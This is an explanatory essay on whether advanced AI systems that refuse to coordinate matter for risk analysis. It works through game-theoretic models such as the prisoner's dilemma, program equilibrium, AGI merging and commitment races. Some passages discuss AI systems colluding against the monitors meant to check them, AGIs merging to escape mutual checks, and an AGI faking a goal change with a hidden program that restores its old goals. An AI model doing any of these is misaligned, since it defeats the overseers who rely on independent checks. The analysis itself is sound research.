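# Whether advanced AI systems that refuse to coordinate can be left out of risk analysis

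## What it means for an AI to refuse to coordinate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. People who study the dangers of such systems work largely with scenarios. They describe how things could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and the damage, and decide whether the scenario deserves attention. In one family of scenarios, several powerful AI systems exist at once, and at least one of them makes no deals or keeps none. Some writers think these scenarios can be dropped, because fighting wastes resources that both sides could have shared, and a sufficiently capable system ought to find the bargain that a less capable one misses. The political scientist Allan Dafoe discussed the strongest form of this view, under the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", in an interview with the careers charity 80,000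 Hours, along with several reasons to doubt it. Others reply that AI designs could vary enormously, and that plenty of clever people already refuse to cooperate.

The two camps can easily talk past each other, because "refuses to coordinate" covers several quite different situations.

### Two small games

Agents coordinate when they choose their actions jointly, by agreement, by convention or by predicting one another, and so reach an outcome that each prefers to acting alone. Signing a treaty and driving on the same side of the road are both examples. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) adds that agents have something to cooperate about only if they could also have reached an outcome that was worse for them. In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the players have nothing to cooperate about, and a chess program that plays to win is not refusing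 to coordinate. Two players with two moves each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the four results, and the paper notes that the players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of them. So agents have the opportunity to refuse a mutually useful deal in nearly every setting.

Why would anyone refuse one? The best-known answer is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a version without prisoners. Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one; Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 0.5 and the other's cap at 1.5. The table gives what each gains or loses compared with no exchange at all, Bill's number first. (Dafoe and colleagues use the same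 payoffs for their own prisoner's dilemma.)

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 1 by giving and 1.5 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill loses 0.5 by giving and gets 0 by keeping. Keeping is better for Bill in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant move. He does not need to guess what Rose will do, or even know what she wants. Keeping is also dominant for Rose, so both keep and each gets 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had given.

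The result is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. It is also inefficient, which Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines as there being another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. An outcome can be both, so showing that a better deal exists does not show that rational agents will reach it. Much of the dispute about AI depends on this point.

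All this applies to a single meeting with no enforceable contract. If Bill and Rose expect to go on trading indefinitely, a strategy such as tit-for-tat (give first, then copy the other's last move) can sustain the exchange. The game also changes if either player can walk away, which gives both a payoff between 0 and 1, say 0.2. Keeping is then no longer dominant, because if one player keeps, the other does better by walking away than by keeping too. But if both walk away, neither can do better by coming back alone, so they are stuck at 0.2 each. An agent that refuses to coordinate may therefore take what it can get or stay out of everybody's way, and the two affect others very differently.

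In the stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs again come from Dafoe and colleagues: catching a hare has a payoff of 0, and trying for the stag alone and failing has a payoff of −1.2.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Neither move is dominant, because each hunter's best reply is to hunt whatever the other hunts. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag. The only reason to hunt hare is a fear that the other hunter will, and that fear need not be large. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.55. At even odds Row hunts hare, and if Column suspects that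 Row is reasoning this way, Column hunts hare too.

Talking helps the players cooperate in the stag hunt but does very little in the cap exchange. A hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by persuading the other to hunt the stag, so "I'm going for the stag" is believable. Bill wants Rose to expect a swap whether or not he intends one, so his promise to swap gives her little reason to believe him. Clifton thinks rational agents are unlikely to both settle for hare when they could catch the stag, though rationality alone doesn't rule it out.

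### Who the other party is

An AI system can coordinate with one kind of partner and refuse another. Self-driving cars are a modest example. Dafoe and colleagues report that cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even over details such as inching forward at intersections. When someone claims that advanced AI will or won't coordinate, it is therefore worth asking with whom.

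People usually imagine an AI system coordinating with another AI system built by someone else. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI systems may communicate with each other much more than humans do and follow the textbook principles of rational choice more closely. Successful coordination between AI systems is not always good for people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and point out that several proposals for building safe AI set systems against one another and rely on them not to cooperate. An AI system's refusal to coordinate would be very welcome if another system had invited it to deceive its overseers.

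In some respects, AI systems would find it harder to bargain with people than with each other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies a standard bargaining model of war to AGI, argues that the usual causes of failed bargains are especially likely between AI and people. People have trouble measuring what an AI system can do and understanding its internal workings, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. Bargaining could therefore fail without ill will on either side, and evidence that AI systems make deals with each other would not establish whether they would make deals with people.

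Developers can run a trained system as millions of instances, so an AI may often meet something very like itself. Suppose Bill's partner in the cap exchange is a near-duplicate that makes the same move as Bill with probability *q*, whichever move he makes. Giving is then worth *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average and keeping is worth 1.5(1 − *q*), so giving is better when *q* is above two thirds. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's. The objection is that Bill's choice does not cause the duplicate's, so whatever the duplicate does, Bill still gets 0.5 more by keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views have committed defenders, so whether two copies would cooperate may depend on which kind of reasoning their training produced.

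Copies of the same AI system do not necessarily share a goal. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical preferences from symmetric ones. For example, two agents have symmetric preferences if each wants to win the same prize, but they are in conflict if only one can win it. Two instances of the same assistant are in this position when they work for rival bidders.

### Why a system might refuse

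Refusal can come from inability, from incentive or from preference, and from the outside the three may look the same.

A system is unable to coordinate when it lacks a skill the deal requires, such as understanding what its partner wants, making itself understood or predicting what the partner will do. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one driving model had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance and another to the left. Both were supposed to clear the road, but together they mostly blocked it. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures between agents with the same objective to become less common as general capabilities improve, but warn that they could still cause trouble in the near term.

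An agent may also refuse to coordinate because of its incentives. Bill understands the swap but keeps his cap because that is his best reply in his situation. A binding contract would change his payoffs, but more intelligence alone would not. The need for a contract blurs the line between incentive and inability, and Clifton classifies the prisoner's dilemma as an "inability to credibly commit", since both prisoners would sign a contract if one were available. It seems clearer to use "inability" when the agent lacks skill and "incentive" when a competent agent refuses because of its options and payoffs. By that definition, the hunter who goes for the hare out of well-founded doubt has an incentive problem, as Bill does. But an AI clever enough to invent a trustworthy contract would be using skill to remove an incentive problem, and much of the optimists' case depends on that possibility.

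An agent may refuse because of its preferences, even when a deal would serve its other aims. Clifton gives spite and unforgivingness as examples. A spiteful agent behaves as though it were trying to minimise another's success, while an unforgiving agent would rather punish its partner indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement.

Spite comes in degrees, as the stag hunt shows. If Row subtracts half of Column's payoff from its own, the shared stag is worth 0.5 to Row, while catching a hare as Column fails with the stag is worth 0.6. Hare was already better for Row when Column hunts hare, so it is now dominant, and no reassurance about Column's intentions will change Row's choice. A binding contract still would, because Row prefers the shared stag at 0.5 to a hare each at 0. If Row subtracts all of Column's payoff, the shared stag is worth nothing to it, and no outcome in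 the table offers an agreement that both would gain from. Clifton regards the extreme cases, in which an agent loses nothing from conflict, as "prima facie quite unlikely", and treats the milder ones as making every other obstacle to agreement worse.

A spiteful AI system might not stay spiteful. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might have reason to rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining. But the paper also lists threatening and blackmail among the abilities that the rewriting could improve, so a system that edited its goals for strategic advantage would not necessarily become more pleasant to deal with.

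An AI's preferences are also distinct from its manners. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe distinguished a cooperative disposition, roughly niceness, from cooperative skill. He said that today's chatbots are nice, but that it is an open question how skilled they are at solving cooperation problems. He also expected that people who use an AI to bargain for them would want it to be faithful more than nice. A faithful delegate would presumably act vindictively if the person it represented was vindictive.

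### What the dismissal claims

Someone who wants to leave non-coordinating AGI out of risk analysis could be claiming that such a system is impossible, that it is too unlikely to count, or that it may well exist but could do little harm.

By far the strongest claim is that an AGI that refuses to coordinate is impossible, and it needs an argument that covers every AGI anyone could build. A single coherent counterexample refutes it, however strange or unlikely. Few people defend the claim explicitly, but some come close. The forum comment *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* argues that cooperation is the rational policy for agents at every scale, from humans to superintelligences, because even a strong agent may one day meet a stronger one and should treat the weak as it would like that stronger agent to treat it. Even if that is right, it is a claim about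 rational agents with long horizons, so it rules out a non-coordinating AGI only if every AGI must be such an agent.

Evidence that AI systems which refuse to coordinate are improbable has to concern the systems people are likely to build, including how developers train them, what the training rewards, and which ones customers keep using. The possibility of a strange mind is not an objection unless there is some way it might come about. Clifton's remark about extreme spite concerns this kind of improbability. Whether a system is too improbable to count also depends on how much harm it could do, because a chance small enough to ignore for a minor accident may be far too large to ignore for a catastrophe.

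The claim that an AI system that refuses to coordinate is harmless accepts that such a system exists. Whether the claim holds depends on what the system could do alone, and on whether the others would notice in time and be able to contain it. The system's psychology matters much less here than its strength relative to everyone else's and whether it refuses by taking what it wants or by withdrawing.

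People tend to conflate these claims. Conflict wastes resources, which is a reason to expect many agents to look for a deal. This point is about probability, but people often treat it as proof that every intelligent agent must look for one. The cap exchange is enough to show that this doesn't follow. The argument that an uncooperative system would lose to a coalition of cooperative ones is about harm. It bears on probability only if the prospect of losing keeps such systems from appearing, or from lasting long enough to matter.

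The opposing argument has two premises. The first is that possible AI designs vary widely, which is close to the orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second is that some intelligent humans refuse to cooperate, so intelligence evidently does not guarantee cooperation in the one case everyone can observe. The argument's defenders conclude that nobody is justified in ruling out an AGI that does not coordinate. It is unclear whether the premises refute the claim that such a system is impossible, that it is improbable, or that it would be harmless.

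## The case that advanced AI systems will reach agreements with each other

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could agree in advance on the likely result, they could divide everything accordingly without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. Suppose two equally strong AI systems want the same 100 units of resources, and a war between them would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 units from fighting. Any split of the 100 units that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

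The two sides don't have to be equally strong. If one AI would win three times out of four, it can expect 60 units from war and its opponent can expect 20, so both gain from any split that gives the stronger one between 60 and 80. The range is 20 units wide in both cases because war would destroy 20 units, so more destructive weapons would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

People still fight wars, often because each side hides its strength or because neither trusts the other to keep a promise. Optimists about AI regard these as engineering problems that software could solve. Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, the general form of this view, is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. This is a claim about ability. The motive is supposed to come from the waste of war, since an AI that could secure a deal worth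 50 units using few resources would have no reason to fight for an expected 40, at least if it cares only about resources.

Some of the expected advantages are mundane. *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022), a blog post, suggests that AI systems might send each other their internal representations of a concept instead of putting it into words. They might also settle in seconds the small negotiations that people don't bother to start, such as asking a photographer's price for using one picture on a blog. These abilities would make deals easier to find, but most of the theoretical work is about ensuring that the parties keep them.

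### Merging

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging into a single agent. The proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the AI prefers. Two AIs agree on how much weight to give each utility function and jointly build a successor that maximises the weighted sum. After checking that it does so, they hand over everything they control, which leaves neither with any means of breaking the deal.

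Suppose, in the example with 100 units, that each AI's satisfaction is the square root of the resources spent on its goal, so that each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. War gives each AI an even chance of getting 80 units, for a satisfaction of √80, or about 8.9, and otherwise nothing. The average is about 4.5, the same as from 20 units for certain. Both AIs now dislike gambling, so each would settle for as little as 20 units. If they merge, a successor that gives the first AI's goal a weight of *w* spends on it the amount *x* that maximises *w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(100 − *x*). At equal weights, it spends 50 units on each goal. When *w* is one third, it spends 20 on the first goal and 80 on the second. Both AIs therefore prefer merging to war at any weight between one third and two thirds, although they still have to bargain over the exact weight.

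Two AIs could hand over everything at once to a successor that both had watched being built. The closest human equivalent may be a dynastic marriage, in which two families leave their claims to a common heir. But parents tend to hold on to their property as long as they can, and cannot inspect the heir's motives.

According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects something similar. AGIs would read each other's code, work out how much control over the future each could expect to win, and adopt a shared utility function that gives each at least that much. Yudkowsky thinks this would be bad for people, because several AGIs that were supposed to keep each other in check could end up acting as one. Dai is also pessimistic. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves through laws that also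 protected human property, but Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need such laws.

Jonathan Paulson has objected that modern AI systems don't look like this. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, and none of them is labelled as a goal. He argues that without explicit utility functions, two AIs could hardly merge theirs any more than two people could. Dai answered that an AI which keeps improving itself will probably end up with a stable, explicit statement of its values, since that would protect it from manipulation and gradual drift and make coordination easier. He added that AIs could negotiate over a successor with compromise values even if neither had a utility function. Another reply was that the merged system could keep both networks, let each score the available options, and add up the scores.

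Before two networks' scores can be added, somebody has to decide how to put them on a common scale. Otherwise a network that rates its favourite option at 1,000 will overrule one whose ratings stop at 10, so each side has a reason to exaggerate. Dai has granted that AIs would probably need to look inside each other's networks to settle the weights. In his first reply to Paulson, he predicts how AI systems will eventually redesign themselves, which nobody can test yet. Paulson's objection therefore leaves merging possible, but at a later and more speculative stage of AI development.

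The systems people would most like to build may also be unable to merge. A corrigible AI lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai points out that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. He sees this as a problem for AI safety because corrigible systems would lose a competitive advantage. It also weakens the prediction that all advanced AIs will merge, because any corrigible systems that developers manage to build would have to stay out.

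### Programs that read each other's code

A less drastic option leaves both systems intact and lets each act on what it can verify about the other. Tennenholtz (2004) worked out a simple version in *Program Equilibrium*, though others had anticipated it. In the earlier example, Bill and Rose each gain 1 by exchanging caps, but each is tempted to keep both. Suppose that instead of choosing directly, each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Bill's program gives if the other program is identical to it and keeps otherwise. If Rose submits the same program, both give and each gets 1. If she submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap, and the best she can get is 0. Neither has a reason to switch programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

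This method doesn't require the players to meet more than once or a court to enforce their agreement. Tennenholtz proved that the same method works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. For any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its threat point (the payoff the others could hold it down to), some set of programs makes that combination an equilibrium, because the programs punish any player who submits a different program.

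*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) closed a remaining gap by showing how two players can randomise jointly. In its example, each player chooses whether to fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. The fair solution is to toss a coin over who gives way, which gives each an average of 5. If the players toss separate coins, they will sometimes both fight or both give way. Even with the best odds, two players who randomise separately and in the same way average only about 3.1 each. In the paper's joint coin toss, each player contributes a random choice and the combination decides the result, so neither can rig it. The paper proves that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can then sustain every average payoff the game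 allows, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can decline to make one.

Such commitments need careful wording. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than the resulting action. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other lawyer is also flexible and is aggressive otherwise, so both spouses benefit from hiring flexible lawyers.

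The theorem removes an obstacle to agreement between agents that have the right commitment devices, but it doesn't predict that they will agree. Kalai and colleagues warn that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. The theorem also covers a huge range of outcomes, including both players fighting for 2 each as well as the coin toss. Similarly, two programs that always keep their caps are in equilibrium with each other.

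*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out a more practical weakness in Tennenholtz's program, which is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two programmers with the same intentions who write their code slightly differently will both keep their caps. In a world full of such programs, each would cooperate with its own copies and defect against all the others. The paper therefore studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms are sound, no program can exploit it.

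It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem doomed to wait for each other. To see why they cooperate, let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

1. If there is a proof of P, there is also a proof that each FairBot cooperates.
2. Each FairBot would then find the proof about the other one and cooperate, so P would be true.
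3. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to establish the first two steps. It therefore proves the statement "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that contains ordinary arithmetic and proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.

So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The programs don't need to share a programming language or even use quite the same axioms.

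That proof lets the programs search forever, which no real program can do. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), FairBots that only search for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, they defect. Barasz and colleagues admit that such programs are often very inefficient.

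A method that takes less computation is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. But the first program then runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. Eventually one of the nested runs cooperates without running its opponent, which ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) points out that programs which simulate their opponents treat any two opponents alike if they behave alike, even if their code differs.

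None of these programs is designed to be kind. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is too generous because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator. Two AIs could thus cooperate well with each other and still exploit anyone who trusted them unconditionally.

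### Seeing part of the other system

Paulson doubts that AIs could understand each other by inspecting their neural networks. He compares this to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans, and thinks it would take far better tools than we have now. An AI could instead give its partner a copy of itself to test in many situations. Paulson replies that AIs would find it hard to contain such a copy safely, for the same reasons that people would.

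Partial knowledge of a partner may be enough for AIs to cooperate. An AI might know its partner only from the answers to a few questions, or know only that they come from the same company. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulates prisoner's dilemmas in which each program has only a belief about which program it faces, and varies how much that belief reveals. When the programs knew more about each other, more cooperation could hold in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs that score well become more common. The replicator result helps with the gap in the theorems because it concerns which equilibrium a population reaches. Programs that learn nothing about each other face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and have no reason to cooperate.

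Duclaux and colleagues mean their results as a warning. They use mutual cooperation to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, and conclude that it matters how much designers let such systems find out. If they are right, agreement between AIs depends on more than intelligence, and designers could make it more or less likely by controlling what the systems see.

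An AI whose network is unreadable could still write a short, readable program, put it in charge of the decision, and show it to its partner. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play this kind of game. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the code had no comments or descriptive strategy names, and it still got 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

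In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The third group wrote feints into its code but did not substantially outscore its opponents.

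These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably read code better. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can make a conditional offer without exposing its own weights. But the submitted program controlled the moves because the experimenters ran it. Outside a laboratory, an AI would have to convince its partner that the program it had shown was in control, and that it wouldn't take back control when the program acted against the AI's interests. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* raises the same doubt about whether AGIs could be sure what code a partner was running. Seeing the code doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) did not settle on cooperation.

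Private information about strength or aims is a separate problem, because a system may need to know more about its partner than what the partner's program will do. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to this case by using programs that disclose private information only if the other side's program is suitable.

### Copies that reason alike

Two copies of the same AI may not need to read anything, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, as Bill could with his near-duplicate. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a later explanation by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students getting the same answer to the same sum. Howard argues that a rational player facing an equally rational player in the same position can assume that they will both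 choose the same thing, and so ought to cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality and thought it required only knowing that the other player was similarly intelligent.

That last step is very controversial. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must be able to consider that its opponent may reason differently, and to take advantage if the opponent plays badly. The argument is most convincing for exact copies in identical situations, and weakens as the copies accumulate different instructions, memories and employers. In the discussion of Paulson's objections, someone asked what would happen if billions of simulated copies of the mathematician John von Neumann came to think they should be in charge. Paulson thought most of them would end up working for whichever people had created them or worked most closely with them, and that cooperating even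 with a near-copy of oneself wasn't trivial.

Even exact copies of an AI may cooperate only if their training taught them to reason in a way that leads to cooperation. Developers could therefore produce a million copies that refuse to coordinate with each other, without giving any of them an unpleasant goal.

### Changing goals to win trust

Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI may have reason to change its own goals, rather than keep them and look for other ways to make a deal binding. They build on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an agent could deter attackers by making itself want revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting them see that desire.

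Promises can work the same way. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she treats it nicely. Once she has done so, giving her the reward would only leave the AGI worse off, so it won't. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. But if she can see that the AGI has rewritten its goals so that it would rather give the reward than break its promise, she can believe the promise. The AGI gives up the reward but gains Alice's good treatment, which leaves it better off even by its original goals.

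Miller and colleagues think three conditions will usually have to hold before an AGI makes such a change: it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly see its goals. Others may also become suspicious of an AGI that they know could make itself honest but doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that would visibly force the person casting it to tell the truth. Anyone who refused to cast it before a business negotiation would look like a liar.

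This is why Miller and colleagues think the argument is in tension with the orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, making an AGI more intelligent shouldn't narrow down what it wants. But a more intelligent AGI would be better at noticing when changing its goals would benefit it, so its intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. They distinguish a strong thesis, that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, that almost every pairing is possible in some environment. They claim counterexamples only to the strong thesis. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep whatever goals it has, so their argument doesn't cover the uncooperative AGI that would be hardest to stop.

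The argument goes much further for AGIs of similar strength. If they compete so fiercely that any slight disadvantage is fatal, each has to devote more and more of its goals to influencing the others, and they may all converge on nearly the same utility function. But Miller and colleagues reach this result only by assuming that the AGIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. The AGIs would all prefer an agreement that let them keep most of their original goals, but each would be tempted to cheat. So they become ideal partners only because they failed to make the agreement that would have served them best, and Miller and colleagues are unsure whether they could avoid that failure.

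An AGI also takes a risk by changing its own goals. In one example from Miller and colleagues, an AGI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt an equal mix of the two goals. They then meet a powerful third AGI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they accept. The AGI that originally wanted paperclips has voluntarily adopted a goal that opposes them. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its original goals would oppose, but its partners would then have had less reason to trust it. An AGI would do even better to fake the change, perhaps by hiding a program that would later restore its old goals, and Miller and colleagues expect other AGIs to look for such tricks. Other AGIs can therefore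 trust a goal change only as far as they can inspect the AGI that made it, so Paulson's doubts about reading neural networks apply again.

### How soon, and for which systems

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI, accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do. But he argues that this ability grows gradually, differs between systems and doesn't come automatically with greater intelligence. Today's systems cannot merge at all. He expects people to hand over control to AI when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, so people would not face a perfectly united coalition while they were still in charge. They would also see a coalition forming and could slow it down.

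The reply was that gradual growth doesn't prevent sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. That is true, but it doesn't answer his point about timing. Even if every AI system eventually learns to make reliable deals, some powerful systems could learn to long before others do. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* also argues that close cooperation is unlikely while AGIs are at roughly human level, because evolution selected humans heavily for their ability to model each other and developers will probably put less emphasis on that ability in AI.

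If the case is sound, it supports the claim that an AGI which refuses to coordinate with other AGIs is improbable, but it applies mainly to mature systems of comparable strength that can verify each other's behaviour and have goals a deal would serve. An AGI that refuses is still possible, since a program that always defects is as easy to write as FairBot, and Barasz and colleagues use one in their proofs. The case also doesn't show that an AGI outside the deal would be harmless.

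## Why capable agents may still fail to agree

A war that destroys part of what two states are fighting over leaves room for a deal that both would prefer, yet states still fight wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tried to explain this without assuming that leaders are irrational or that other people bear the losses for them. He found that most of the usual explanations don't identify what keeps states from reaching such a deal, as a proper explanation must. For example, the absence of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they fight when both would prefer a deal.

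Fearon found only two obstacles to agreement convincing. One side may hide its strength or its willingness to fight, or it may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. He thought a third obstacle, that some prizes can't be divided, was logically possible but less convincing. Clifton applies this list to AGI in one part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), and adds two more causes. Agents may fail to settle on the same deal, or they may have preferences that make conflict less bad for them. Leaving such preferences aside, Clifton believes the list covers every way that agents maximising expected value can reach an inefficient outcome, apart from a few implausible cases.

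Optimists have a good answer to Fearon's obstacles, since AIs that could prove facts about themselves and make binding promises would overcome them all. Clifton's additions are harder to answer, because they can prevent agreement even between AIs that have both abilities.

### When one side hides its strength

Suppose A and B are again contesting 100 units, and a war would leave 80 for the winner, but A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak and considers each equally likely. A would win a war with probability 0.3 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, so a strong B can expect 56 units from fighting and a weak B only 24. A makes a single offer, and B fights if the offer is less than it expects to get from war.

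If A offers 56 units, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 44. If A offers 24, a weak B accepts and A keeps 76, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 24. B is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the low offer is worth 50 to A on average. Because 50 is more than 44, a rational A makes the low offer, even though it has an even chance of leading to war.

A has made no mistake here. It knows the odds exactly and would make the same offer again. Yet when B turns out to be strong, the two sides go to war, and A can expect 24 units and B 56. A split of 34 and 66 would have given each side 10 more.

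B can't solve the problem by saying it is strong. A weak B would say the same thing, because convincing A would raise the offer from 24 to 56. Proof would work better, and a strong B that could show A its forces would have a reason to do so if it could expect some share of the 20 units that peace saves. B would then look weak if it showed nothing. Economists call this unravelling, and Clifton notes that it sometimes leads every agent to reveal everything just because revealing is possible.

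Sometimes, though, B can't safely prove its strength, because that strength depends on a secret weapon that A could copy or disable after seeing it. Clifton suggests that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only the facts the bargain requires. Alternatively, A could first bind itself not to exploit what B reveals. B could then reveal everything, and the two could settle the contest by a lottery with the same odds as the war. Clifton argues that AIs with such tools always have an efficient equilibrium available, so hidden information would cause wars only among AIs that couldn't build the tools.

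### When a promise will not last

Suppose instead that the two AIs know everything about each other and are equally strong today, but B is building a data centre that will give it a 90% chance of winning a war. If A attacks now, it can expect to get 40 units. If it waits until the data centre is running, it can expect only 8 from fighting, so B will have no reason to offer more. B would promise A 45 units in return for peace while it builds, and both would prefer that split to war. But A foresees that B won't keep the promise, so it attacks now.

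Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make a lasting promise, not from the growth in power alone. The rising side doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it would offer concessions if it could guarantee that it would keep them. In Clifton's account, B could bind itself to stay at its present strength or to compensate A later. An AI that could write the promise into its own code, or merge with A, would remove this cause of war.

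People may well end up in A's position. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites shifts in power as one source of commitment problems between AI and people. A promise that another AI could verify by reading code might give little assurance to people who couldn't read the code.

Fearon's examples of prizes that can't be divided are the throne of Spain, which only one prince can occupy, and the dispute over abortion within a country. He doesn't find either wholly convincing, because the parties can usually add a payment, bring in another issue, take turns or draw lots. Clifton points out that drawing lots for a holy site works only if the loser will accept the result, which again requires a binding promise. AIs that could toss a coin jointly and commit to the result wouldn't have this problem.

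### Commitments that clash

Even AIs with all these abilities have to choose one of the many agreements they could keep, and they will usually prefer different ones. Suppose again that A and B are equally strong. Each can stay flexible or be firm, which means irrevocably committing itself to fight unless it gets 58 of the 100 units. Two flexible AIs split the units evenly. A flexible AI gives in to a firm one and takes 42, since war would bring it only 40. Two firm AIs fight. The table shows how many units each can expect, with A's number first.

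| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 50, 50 | 42, 58 |
| **A is firm** | 58, 42 | 40, 40 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If A thinks B will be flexible with probability *p*, being firm is worth 40 + 18*p* to A and being flexible is worth 42 + 8*p*, so being firm is better whenever *p* is above one fifth. If each AI thinks there is a one in three chance that the other will be flexible, both commit to being firm and go to war.

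The war happens because both AIs can make binding commitments. If they couldn't, either could notice the clash, back down and take 42. Inspecting each other's code would help only if they did it before committing. But an AI that commits first and lets the other see its commitment gets 58, so each has a reason to commit quickly. Clifton calls this the problem of commitment races, and concludes that agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to, however good they are at commitment and disclosure.

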